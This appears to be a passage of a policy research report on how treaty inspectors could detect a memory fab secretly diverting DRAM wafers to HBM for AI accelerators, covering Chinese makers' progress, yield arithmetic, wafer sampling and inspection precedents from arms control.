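A maker without a spare cleanroom would have to build one. According to the TechPowerUp item on CXMT's DDR5 yields, CXMT took 12 months to build a fab's cleanroom, compared with two years for its competitors. Construction could therefore overlap with die design and add little to the total time.

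CXMT has already done most of this learning, and it wouldn't have to repeat it at each new plant. If a treaty began in 2027, most of its commodity lines would be in case B. The two to three years of warning would apply only to makers that had not yet started learning, such as Nanya.

### Starting without DRAM: YMTC and XMC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and its affiliate XMC have a harder task than CXMT, because YMTC makes NAND flash, which stores data without the capacitors that DRAM needs, so it has to learn to make DRAM cells as well as HBM. In 2025 TrendForce relayed a Reuters report that YMTC was developing TSV packaging to stack DRAM into HBM. XMC makes wafers for the Huawei effort described earlier.

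YMTC has relevant experience in bonding. According to South Korean media reports summarised by 林, Samsung and SK hynix recently licensed YMTC's Xtacking technology for bonding wafers. But if CXMT's losses were mostly in the core dies, bonding skill would solve only the easier part of the problem.

It is too early to know whether this route works. In July 2026, 백 and 안, analysts at the South Korean broker Hana Securities, described CXMT as the only Chinese DRAM maker aiming to mass-produce HBM3 or later. An agreement should still cover large NAND plants, because their cleanrooms could be refitted for DRAM, as Samsung is doing at Hwaseong. Nomura expected YMTC to have capacity for about 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Converting part of that capacity would take much longer than switching a DRAM line, and inspectors could watch for the new tools this would require.

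### What outsiders detected

CXMT announced little about its HBM programme but wasn't trying to hide it. It sent samples to several companies, started a large stacking plant and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026. This made the programme much easier for outsiders to detect than one run by a state cheating on a treaty.

TrendForce's readers learned of the tool purchases from MyDrivers' account at the end of December 2024, three to six months after the purchases reportedly began. A delay like that could use up much of the warning time in case B. News of production came faster, probably because customers were involved. The Information reported the trial run at the end of August 2026, the same month the run reportedly began. It cited two unnamed people and named Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon as companies testing the memory. The Investor noted that none of the three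 companies had publicly confirmed the production or the tests. Reuters' October report also relied on two unnamed sources.

Company accounts were less useful. EconoTimes reports that CXMT had revenue of 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much HBM it made. The period also ended before HBM3E production reportedly began in November.

Forecasts of when production would start were often wrong, some too early and others too late. In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* reported SemiAnalysis's view that HBM3E could come in 2026, while other analysts expected it in 2027. The table compares the main reports with later evidence.

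| Date | Source | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | Tom's Hardware | HBM2 in mass production | Customers were still receiving samples in December |
| June 2025 | Liang and Li | HBM3E launch in 2027 | Too late, if production began in November 2026 |
| September 2025 | Chen | HBM3E mass production in 2026 | Right about the year, but output was limited |
| November 2025 | DIGITIMES | HBM3 mass production in 2026 | Delayed, and HBM3E overtook it |
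| July 2026 | 백 and 안 | HBM3E probably in development for 2027 | Trial production began a month later |
| October 2026 | Popa, citing Reuters | Limited HBM3E production within two months | Apparently right |

The analysts who expected HBM3E in 2027 were wrong by only a few months, which is good for a commercial forecast. An error of that size would matter much more to inspectors, because a case A switch takes only about half a year. Construction progress at the Shanghai plant would also have been a poor way to predict the timing, since production apparently began before the plant was finished.

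Outsiders also disagreed about how advanced CXMT was. 신 (2026), in *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년*, reported an assessment in September that the company was three to five years behind its South Korean competitors in yield and performance. Three months later, MyDrivers put the gap at about two years. Yield estimates for CXMT's commodity memory also differed. The article reposted on the defence forum gave its DRAM yield as 52.2%, while TechPowerUp reported 90% for DDR5, though the two figures may cover different processes or years.

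Outsiders knew least about quantity. EconoTimes describes three main fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, or about 300,000 in total, while Nomura puts the total at 350,000. The figures may cover different dates or sites, but the 50,000-wafer difference is almost as large as CXMT's whole planned HBM line. Outsiders could tell roughly when CXMT started making HBM, but they could not have told from public estimates whether 50,000 wafers a month were going into HBM or commodity memory.

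A via count would probably have identified CXMT's dies, but the US legal limit might not have covered them. The US rule applies only to dies with more than 3,000 vias, and HardverFokusz.hu reports 3,000 per layer for CXMT's HBM3E. If that round number is accurate, the die falls just outside the rule. The treaty limit of about 1,000 suggested earlier would cover it.

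## How much HBM a diverted share could yield, and whether accounts would show it

A large memory fab that secretly moved 5% of its wafers to HBM could make enough for roughly 6,000 to 35,000 accelerators a month, depending mainly on yield. Its accounts would probably reveal the missing output if the fab had made the same product for years and inspectors could measure its yield themselves, but probably not during a product change. No published source seems to work this out, so the totals are inferences, and several rest on assumptions that inspectors would have to replace with measurements.

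### A fab that diverts 5% of its wafers

Take a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, about the size of each of CXMT's main fabs.

| Step | Assumption | Result for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers diverted | 5% of 100,000 | 5,000 wafers |
| Core dies per wafer | 640, for dies of 100 mm² | 3.2 million dies |
| Core dies that work | 60% | 1.92 million good dies |
| Dies per stack | 8 | 240,000 stacks |
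| Stacks that work | 90% | 216,000 good stacks |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | Memory for 27,000 accelerators |

The die size matches SK hynix's 16-gigabit HBM3. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the die area gives about 707 dies, but about 67 of those are lost at the round edge. The two yields are guesses. Together they mean that 54% of the core dies end up in working stacks, compared with about 25% at CXMT and 70% at SK hynix.

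The example leaves out the base dies. If the fab also made those, at 100 mm² each and 90% yield, they would use about 1 in 13 of the diverted wafers and cut output to about 200,000 stacks. The example also assumes that no stacks are lost when another plant joins them to processors.

Newer dies are probably somewhat larger. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a processor package with eight twelve-die HBM4 stacks contains over 12,000 mm² of silicon, and that the memory's area can be more than eight times the processor's. That is roughly 100 to 125 mm² per die, depending on whether the 12,000 mm² includes the processor and the base dies.

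Larger dies lower a wafer's output because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a paper on the cost of multi-die chips, calculates the second effect with the standard formula for die yield, (1 + *DS*/*c*)^(−*c*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit area, *S* is the die's area and *c* describes how much the defects cluster. If 60% of 100 mm² dies work, the formula gives about 55% for 120 mm² dies at almost any value of *c*.

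The next table varies the example while keeping the 5,000 wafers fixed.

| Change | Dies per wafer | Core dies that end up in working stacks | Dies per stack | Stacks a month | Accelerators a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 54% | 8 | 216,000 | 27,000 |
| Yield like SK hynix's | 640 | 70% | 8 | 280,000 | 35,000 |
| Yield like CXMT's | 640 | 25% | 8 | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| Die of 120 mm² | 528 | 50% | 8 | 163,000 | 20,400 |
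| Twelve dies per stack | 640 | 51% | 12 | 137,000 | 17,100 |
| Die of 141 mm², twelve per stack, yield like CXMT's | 446 | 25% | 12 | 46,000 | 5,800 |

The last row is close to a worst case, since 141 mm² is the footprint of SK hynix's whole HBM4 part and a core die can't be larger than that. Taller stacks reduce memory output by less than the table suggests. Moving from eight dies per stack to twelve cuts the number of stacks by 37%, but each stack holds 50% more, so total memory falls by only 5%. A state with a fixed number of processors might prefer the taller stacks.

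### How small losses multiply

Bonding losses compound as a stack gets taller. At a 99% success rate per bond, the yield falls from about 92% with eight core dies to 85% with sixteen. At 95% per bond, stacks of eight, twelve and sixteen would yield 66%, 54% and 44%. The example's 90% yield corresponds to about 98.7% per bond, the rate also used in the table's twelve-die row.

Faulty dies and vias also reduce the yield. *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) gives a formula for stacks made by bonding whole wafers together, which multiplies the yields of every die, bonding step and layer of vias. If a maker stacked untested dies with a 60% yield, only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of eight-die stacks would have no bad die. HBM makers therefore test the dies and stack only those that pass. The worked example assumes that this test is perfect. If 1% of the dies that passed were bad,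 the stacking yield would fall from 90% to about 83%.

The same arithmetic explains why HBM dies have spare vias. If a die had 5,000 vias and needed all of them, and each had a 99.99% chance of working, only 61% of dies would have no failed vias. TrendForce expects via yield to become a critical bottleneck at twelve or sixteen layers.

These formulas treat failures as independent, but a badly adjusted bonder might ruin every stack it makes for a day. The average yield could still be the same, but monthly output would be less predictable.

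### Three wafers for one

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in the company's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) that HBM took more than twice as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. Three months later, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the ratio at about three for HBM3E made on the same DRAM generation. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron repeated the "3-to-1 trade ratio" and said it expected the ratio to rise with each generation of HBM. S&P Global (2026) summarises comments by the Micron executive Bhatia that the ratio was more than three by June 2026.

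Mehrotra gave three causes. An HBM3E die is roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die with the same capacity, each stack needs a logic die as well, and the complicated stacking lowers yields. If die size accounts for a factor of two, the other two causes together must account for a factor of 1.5.

In May 2024, TrendForce put HBM yields at 50–60% and the wafer area at 60% more than for other DRAM, I-Connect007 reported. If 90% of DDR5 dies work, that implies a ratio of 2.4 to 2.9 before counting base dies. Two months earlier, TrendForce had estimated that HBM dies were 35–45% larger and yields 20–30% lower, which implied a ratio of only about 1.7 to 2.2. Micron also has a commercial reason to stress the ratio, since a shortage of ordinary memory raises the price of everything it sells. Three is a reasonable round number for an experienced maker, but the actual ratio varies.

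The worked example gives a similar ratio. If the same 5,000 wafers were used for DDR5, each would hold about 1,250 dies. At 90% yield, they would supply 5.6 million good 16-gigabit dies, or about 11 million gigabytes. As HBM, they supply 3.5 million gigabytes, so the ratio of DDR5 to HBM output is 3.3. The match is only approximate because the DDR5 die comes from a newer DRAM generation than the HBM3 die. At CXMT's yield, the ratio would be about seven.

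The ratio helps inspectors because every gigabyte of hidden HBM leaves a gap of three or more gigabytes in the plant's commodity output. A less competent HBM maker leaves a larger gap per gigabyte.

### An estimate of Chinese output

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula estimated in AI Frontiers that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. They assumed that each accelerator would use eight stacks and that 70% of the packaged accelerators would work.

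The calculation is correct only if "dies" means finished stacks. Seven million stacks, multiplied by 0.7 and divided by eight stacks per accelerator, gives 612,500 accelerators. Seven million individual core dies would make only 875,000 stacks of eight, enough for about 77,000 accelerators after applying the same 0.7 factor, or one-eighth as many.

If the estimate counts stacks, 7 million would take about 13,500 wafers a month at the worked example's yields, which give about 43 good stacks per wafer. At 25% yield, they would take about 29,000 wafers a month. CXMT had planned to use 60,000, so the estimate was plausible in February. It now looks much too high for 2026, because CXMT's HBM3 was delayed and its HBM3E reportedly entered limited production only in November.

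The estimate is still useful for judging the scale of a diversion. At the worked example's yields, a fab that diverted 5% for a full year would make 2.6 million stacks, or 37% of what Grunewald and Akula expected from all of China.

### Wafers in, memory out

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it. For a DRAM fab, two equations cover most of it:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + growth in unfinished wafers

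finished wafers × dies per wafer × die yield = good dies shipped + growth in stock

Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014) separates the two kinds of loss. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the fab. Workers or machines may break a wafer, skip a step or use the wrong recipe. Inspections along the line or an electrical test at the end usually catch these mistakes. Die yield is the share of dies on the finished wafers that work.

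If the example fab scrapped no wafers and used them all for DDR5 at 90% yield, it would make 112.5 million good dies a month. Diversion would remove 5.6 million of those. The operator would have to explain the missing dies, and could do so in at least five ways.

| False entry | What the plant would report | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap | 5,000 extra ruined wafers a month | The ruined wafers themselves |
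| Die yield | 85.5% instead of 90% | Tests on wafers they chose |
| Unfinished wafers | 5,000 more in the fab every month | A count of the boxes on the floor |
| Stock | 5.6 million more unsold dies every month | A count in the warehouse |
| Wafer starts | 95,000 instead of 100,000 | Deliveries from wafer suppliers |

A plant can't hide diversion for long by recording the missing wafers as unfinished or in stock, because the gap between its records and its actual holdings keeps growing. If a wafer spends four months in the fab, about 400,000 are there at any time. After six months of diversion, the plant would have to claim 430,000, and a count would find 30,000 missing. A false yield is easier to maintain, since the plant can report the same number every month without needing extra wafers on hand to match it.

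Financial accounts would be a poor substitute for counting. Diverting five per cent of a quarter's output would take about four and a half days of production. Micron reported that its inventory fell from 170 days to 159 in a single quarter of 2023, and it was down to 126 days by late 2025. These figures include flash and unfinished goods as well as DRAM, so they can't be compared directly with one fab, but they show that a company's stocks routinely move by more than the diverted amount.

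The balance also fails if the state buys 5,000 undeclared wafers and runs them alongside the declared 100,000, because every declared wafer still becomes commodity memory and the accounts for those wafers are accurate. Inspectors would have to check the suppliers' deliveries and the fab's real capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes fab inspections that include inventory audits and checks of claimed manufacturing capacity, which could provide some of this information.

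### When a 5% shortfall stands out

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who have to allow for errors in measuring bulk material, memory inspectors could count wafers and dies almost exactly. But they would have to estimate how many good dies the plant should have made.

Yields vary a lot. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) studied detailed die yields from five chip plants and found high random variation in all but the best, though his data are more than thirty years old. In a later Semiconductor Digest case study from a large memory fab, engineers counted batches with yields below 80% as low.

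Variation in yield between batches would hardly affect a monthly total. The example fab starts about 4,000 batches of 25 wafers a month. If batch yields varied independently with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the monthly average would have a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. Problems that affect the whole plant for weeks, such as a contaminated chemical or a new recipe, would matter more because they wouldn't average out.

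Suppose inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty months and want a 95% chance of noticing a 5% shortfall in any single month. The error in their estimate of the plant's expected output must then have a standard deviation of at most about 1.5%. The table shows two cases with invented but plausible errors, given as percentages of monthly output.

| Source of error (standard deviation) | Mature product | Yield ramp or new DRAM generation |
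|---|---|---|
| Expected die yield | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Unfinished wafers and stock | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Scrap | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Combined error | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Chance of noticing a 5% shortfall in one month | 99% | 31% |

Diversion is difficult to detect during a yield ramp, the period in which a plant learns to make a new product, because nobody knows exactly what the yield should be. CXMT's DDR5 yield rose from 50% to 80% and later passed 90%. If yield is rising by one point a month, a plant that hides a 5% diversion in its yield figures looks about four or five months behind schedule, as honest plants often are. Past ramps are also an unreliable guide, since Micron says its yields have risen faster with each new DRAM generation.

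Moving to a newer DRAM generation also reduces the number of wafers the same machines can finish, because each wafer needs more processing steps. Partly for this reason, Micron expected to end its 2024 fiscal year with a "low double-digit percentage" less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) report that it had also cut wafer starts by nearly 30% from their peak as demand fell. An inspector who relied on an old capacity figure could be wrong by several times the diverted share. During the change, the fab also makes both old and new dies, which differ in size and yield, so inspectors would need a separate balance for each.

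Diversion would become somewhat easier to detect over time, because a plant that kept diverting would have to keep reporting a poor yield long after similar plants had improved. But a maker that already has an HBM design and tools needs only about half a year to switch, so the first stacks could leave the plant before the pattern became clear.

Even the 99% figure depends on an honest baseline, because a plant that reported a yield of 85.5% from its first declaration would never show a drop. Inspectors could detect this by choosing finished wafers at random and watching the plant test them. If yields varied between wafers with a standard deviation of eight points, testing 100 wafers would give the average to within about 1.6 points, with 95% confidence. That is accurate enough to expose a false 85.5%, which would be 4.5 points too low.

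### Picking wafers at random

Inspectors could also look for the HBM wafers directly. If a share *f* of the wafers are HBM and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1−(1−*f*)ⁿ.

| Share diverted | Accelerators a month in the worked example | Wafers for a 50% chance | Wafers for a 90% chance | Wafers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27,000 | 14 | 45 | 59 |
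| 1% | 5,400 | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 540 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

A 95% chance of catching a diversion requires sampling about three divided by *f* wafers, where *f* is the diverted share. The size of the fab hardly matters, so 59 wafers are enough to catch a 5% diversion at any plant. This test is much easier than the material balance and doesn't depend on knowing the yield.

Inspectors still have to decide how small a diversion they want to catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, sets an amount of material that matters, works out how many items a state would have to empty to get it, and then calculates how many items to check (Geist 2017, *IAEA Sampling Plan*). In Geist's example, a state would need to take 15 of 100 fuel assemblies, and inspectors check five to have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion. The agency's formula is an approximation,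 but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact method gives the same sample size or one at most three items smaller.

The same method would work for HBM. If a treaty set the amount that matters at enough memory for 10,000 accelerators a year, a state would need to divert about 1,850 of the fab's 1.2 million wafers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would need to check about 1,940 wafers a year, or just over 160 a month.

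A state would gain little by diverting more slowly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes random checks on AI chips to detect forbidden training runs, found that spreading a run over up to 100 times as long barely reduces the chance of detection. With 59 wafers checked every month, a fab would face a 95% chance of detection whether it diverted 5% of its wafers for one month or 1% for five months. At either rate, the fab could start an average of about 1,700 HBM wafers, enough for 9,000 accelerators, before inspectors sampled one. Many of those wafers would still be in production by then.

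These numbers hold only if inspectors choose wafers at random and take each one from a different box. A plant that knows which wafers inspectors will choose can keep the HBM out of the sample, so the plant and the inspectors would need a way to draw lots that neither could manipulate, which is the subject of *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). Separate boxes matter because a plant would probably run HBM in whole boxes, so 59 wafers from only three boxes would give a 14% chance of detection instead of 95%.

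The second condition is that inspectors can sample from all the wafers in the plant. If the diverted wafers are in a locked room or missing from the plant's database, no sample of the other wafers will find them. Inspectors could make wafers harder to hide by selecting places to check on the factory floor and in storage, as well as entries on the plant's list.

The wafers must also be at a stage where inspectors can recognise HBM. If inspectors can recognise it only after the via step, and a quarter of the wafers in the fab have passed that step, they would need to sample 239 wafers at random instead of 59. They could avoid this by sampling only wafers that should already have passed the via step.

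Some HBM wafers might go unrecognised even then. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which studies inspections for hidden data centres, shows that if each inspection succeeds only with probability *d*, inspectors need about 1/*d* times as many inspections. In a stack of eight core dies, the top die can have no vias, so an inspector who looked only for vias could miss one HBM wafer in eight and would need to sample 67 wafers instead of 59. Sampling more wafers doesn't help if the test misses every HBM wafer, for example because the plant adds all its vias somewhere else.

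Sampling becomes much harder at a plant that already makes declared HBM, because finding an HBM wafer there is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to estimate HBM's share of wafers, and telling a true 25% from a declared 20%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, would take about 750 random wafers. An agreement could make this easier by requiring makers to keep declared HBM in separate buildings or on separate lines, so that a single HBM wafer anywhere else would be a violation.

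## What past inspections and treaty drafts suggest

No arms control agreement appears to have put inspectors inside a memory fab, so the nearest precedents are inspections of uranium enrichment plants, a Soviet missile factory and civilian chemical plants. Each could make permitted or forbidden products with much the same equipment. These precedents are good evidence of how much access states will grant, but weaker evidence that the same methods would detect HBM production, because a memory fab differs from all of these plants in important ways.

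### Enrichment plants

An enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make low-enriched uranium, which fuels power reactors, and highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb.

Nuclear inspectors have had to negotiate for access. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former inspection official recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. They could look at it only from outside, so they couldn't be sure that it wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it too far. Six countries then worked out a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

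IAEA guidance for designers of enrichment plants describes current inspections. Inspectors check the whole inventory once a year and usually return about once a month. They weigh cylinders of uranium, measure the enrichment and aim to verify a random sample of at least 20% of the material flowing through the plant. They can also make infrequent, unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls to look for new pipes, valves or places to draw off gas. Since 1996 they have taken environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with a cloth, because stray particles can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

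The operator can still hide most of the centrifuge technology. Inspectors may have to follow a fixed route that lets them see the pipes but not the sensitive parts of the centrifuges. If changing the route isn't enough, the operator can cover sensitive equipment. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, sealed by both the agency and the state.

A similar schedule would suit a memory fab. Monthly visits would give inspectors around six chances to find HBM wafers before a case A maker finished its first stacks. Inspectors would also need to examine a much smaller share of the plant's output. Checking 59 random wafers from a fab's monthly output of 100,000, or 0.06%, would give a 95% chance of catching a 5% diversion. A single HBM wafer is enough to expose a plant that declared none, whereas nuclear inspectors also have to check that quantities of permitted uranium match the plant's declarations.

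But HBM leaves no trace comparable to uranium particles, because it consists of silicon, copper, oxides and other materials found throughout the chip industry. Traces of solder or temporary glue might suggest advanced packaging, but they wouldn't show which product the plant had packaged. Once the HBM wafers had left, inspectors would learn almost nothing from wiping a machine with a cloth. They would have to arrive while the wafers were there or rely on the plant's records.

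The IAEA's "mailbox" approach could make those records more reliable. The operator regularly files its inventory in a record it can't later change, and inspectors arrive at random to compare the record with what is in the plant. A fab's operator could file the location and declared product of every box of wafers each day. It would have to make any false entry before knowing whether inspectors were coming.

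### The missile plant at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of land-based missiles. It was in force from June 1988 to August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to assemble a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that looked similar from the outside. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent post at the plant's exit.

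*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a precedent for monitoring chip production. The INF Treaty provided for thirteen years of inspections. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle leaving a monitored missile plant that was large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, describes CargoScan, an enormous X-ray machine meant to scan every railcar that left carrying a missile.

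According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, 23 contractors, including engineers, linguists and chefs, staffed the post alongside a small group of American military personnel. Thirty such posts at memory plants would need about 700 contractors, so staffing is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The Soviets could keep almost everything inside the plant secret because the monitoring took place at the exit. Even so, the two sides disagreed in March 1990 over whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. According to FAS, they agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns, and inspectors had the machine running by the end of the month. That was 21 months after the treaty took effect. An agreement that relied on new instruments at fabs could face a similar delay before they were running, long enough for a case A maker to complete a switch.

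Exit monitoring worked at Votkinsk because missiles are big, but it would be harder with HBM stacks, which are tiny. In the earlier example, a fab diverting 5% of its wafers produced 216,000 stacks a month. Even if each stack were as large as SK hynix's HBM4, about 12.8 by 11 by 0.8 millimetres, together they would fill only about 24 litres. Protective trays would take up several times more space, but a few suitcases might still hold enough memory for 27,000 accelerators. Inspectors at a stacking plant's exit would have to search bags and small parcels as well as vehicles.

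The method fits a wafer fab better. A fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month ships about 4,000 boxes of 25, or roughly 130 a day. Inspectors at the exit could choose some of the boxes and check the wafers for vias with an infrared microscope, without seeing the fab's machines. These checks would catch HBM wafers on their way to another site for stacking, but a plant that did its own stacking could ship finished stacks instead of wafers.

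### Chemical plants that change products

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but has to allow for a large civilian chemical industry. A multipurpose chemical plant makes a series of different products in the same reactors and pipes, much as a fab runs different masks and recipes on the same machines. The convention's rules for civilian plants are closer to the problem of monitoring memory fabs than the rules Scher and colleagues point to, which cover the 97 declared weapons plants.

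The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets inspection rules according to the chemicals a plant makes. For plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice, can normally stay for no more than 24 hours, and can visit a site at most twice in a calendar year. For plants that handle certain chemicals more closely linked to weapons, inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and may take samples to check that it isn't making undeclared chemicals from the convention's lists. The host can limit access to parts of the site and records unrelated to these checks.

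Inspectors could visit a plant at most twice a year, and possibly much less often, which is too seldom to catch a case A switch reliably. The long notice would also weaken inspections more at a fab than at a chemical plant, where residues can remain in pipes and vessels after the product has gone. The 5,000 HBM wafers diverted each month in the example would fit into 200 boxes, which staff could remove in a day, leaving nothing as useful behind. Via etchers are harder to move because they depend on fixed gas, vacuum and power connections. An inspection announced five days ahead would therefore be much better at finding HBM tools than HBM wafers.

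### US limits on SK hynix's plants in China

US export controls restrict what a foreign company can do at its memory plants. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian, China, using a lot of American equipment. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the United States expanded the company's "Validated End User" status in 2023, which let it bring in American tools indefinitely. Washington revoked that status at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences. These allow certain equipment, up to set quantities, but none for upgrading technology or expanding capacity. SK hynix received approval for 2026 and was still negotiating the terms for 2027 in early November.

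Nam describes the terms for SK hynix's Chinese plants as a group, so they presumably apply to Wuxi. The main check comes at delivery, when the US government can refuse to license a tool. Nam mentions no routine inspections to see what the plants make. If SK hynix wanted to add a TSV line at Wuxi, the United States would probably treat that as an upgrade and block the American tools. Blocking them could delay a plant in case B but would have little effect on one in case A.

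US officials and SK hynix also disagree about what counts as an expansion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that US officials held up approval for equipment at Dalian. According to Nam, SK hynix argues for approval because it would be filling an empty cleanroom, not building a new facility. If a treaty capped the number or size of memory plants, a state could make the same argument after filling an empty hall with TSV tools. A limit on the tools would be harder to evade.

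The United States can impose these terms because SK hynix depends on American toolmakers. A state with its own suppliers would have less to lose. Licensing also doesn't require the host country's agreement, so the Chinese example is weak evidence of whether a government would accept limits on its own memory industry.

### What AI treaty drafts say about memory

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty text under which new AI chips would be monitored from fabrication, including the fabrication of HBM, until they reached a declared data centre. If monitoring a plant weren't feasible, it would have to stop making AI chips. The draft covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips and relevant hardware as well as those known to do so, which could include ordinary DRAM fabs.

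They call the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor", partly because two or three companies dominate HBM. They add that China has an emerging supply chain and that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its appearance. The small number of companies makes it easier to know where to send inspectors, but it doesn't help inspectors sort HBM from DDR5, because the same companies make both in large quantities. The draft leaves the definitions and monitoring methods for production plants to an unwritten annex, which would have to include a way to tell HBM from ordinary DRAM.

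The draft has a potentially serious gap for memory. If a monitored plant closes or changes its purpose, the treaty's technical body oversees the change and, if satisfied, ends the monitoring. Monitoring could therefore end at a plant that had switched from HBM to DDR5 but kept its TSV tools, and so could quickly switch back. The technical body could close this gap by refusing to end monitoring until the tools were gone.

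*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as high, and estimates that they would take less than a year to design and implement. Inspectors would tour the plant, use cameras and interview employees. A "high" rating means that the authors, Scher and Thiergart, know of no major technological hurdles. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. If governments are that committed, a year seems reasonable for getting inspectors and cameras into fabs. Agreeing on an instrument that examines secret products could take longer, as it did at Votkinsk.

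Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about tracking raw materials and components, which they give a medium rating and one to three years. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Blank wafers are certainly not specific to AI, but counting them would still help inspectors check a fab's total output.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and find that six include tracking of chip production, while only three include fab inspections. They expect chip tracking, transfer controls and the power to halt untracked fabs to be enough for now to control new chips, partly because only three firms make HBM. That reason is weaker now that CXMT has reportedly started producing HBM3E, in November. Halting production would also be a much harder decision for memory than for AI chips, because a suspect DRAM fab may supply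 millions of phones and computers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs infeasible today, but a state could instead divert wafers to HBM within a declared fab.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that governments monitor chips by working with chipmakers and taking finished chips apart. A teardown would easily identify HBM, but only in chips that inspectors can obtain, and a state wouldn't hand over the ones it was hiding.

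*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why states might resist inspections even if they intended to comply. It describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which inspectors need information to confirm compliance but their visits may also reveal military or commercial secrets. How bad the tradeoff is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the inspection exposes, and how much other states already know from their own intelligence. An inspection method that revealed only whether the state was complying might avoid the tradeoff.

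They also point out that a state can easily prove that it has something but may struggle to prove that it doesn't. It helps if the supply of a necessary input is known and limited, because the more of it a state can account for, the less it could be using in secret. In a DRAM fab, that input would be wafers, if inspectors could also rule out undeclared deliveries.

None of these works appears to test whether inspectors could tell HBM from commodity DRAM at a declared fab, or how quickly such a fab could switch. They are useful for designing an agreement that covers memory, but their optimistic conclusions about chip production aren't evidence that inspectors would catch a switch to HBM.

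### Four points at which to monitor

An agreement could check all DRAM wafers, watch the TSV step, watch stacking, or wait until someone joins the HBM to a processor. For each point, the table estimates how much warning of diversion inspectors could get before the first usable stacks are made. The estimates are inferred from the switching times of established makers and CXMT. Inspectors would lose some of this warning time between visits.

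| Monitoring point | What it catches | Intrusiveness | Warning in case A | Warning in case B | Warning in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM wafers | HBM designs, even before the vias exist | Very high: every DRAM fab and the layout of its products | 6–7 months, perhaps 3 at the fastest | 6–7 months | 6–7 months, probably over a year from trial wafers |
| TSV step | HBM wafers and the tools that make their vias | Moderate: a few machines inside the fab | 3–4 months, less at the fastest | 13–19 months if the state reports tool orders | About two years from tool orders, perhaps one for HBM2 |
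| Stacking | Thinned wafers, unfinished stacks and specialised bonders | Moderate: packaging methods, but little about how the DRAM is made | Under 2 months | Under 2 months, or about 8 from tool orders | Under 2 months, or about two years from tool orders |
| Joining HBM to processors | Stacks from any source, including secret fabs | Low for memory makers, higher for accelerator makers | None | None | None |

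Of these methods, only checking all DRAM wafers would catch a state that ships HBM wafers elsewhere before making the vias, but it requires access to die layouts.

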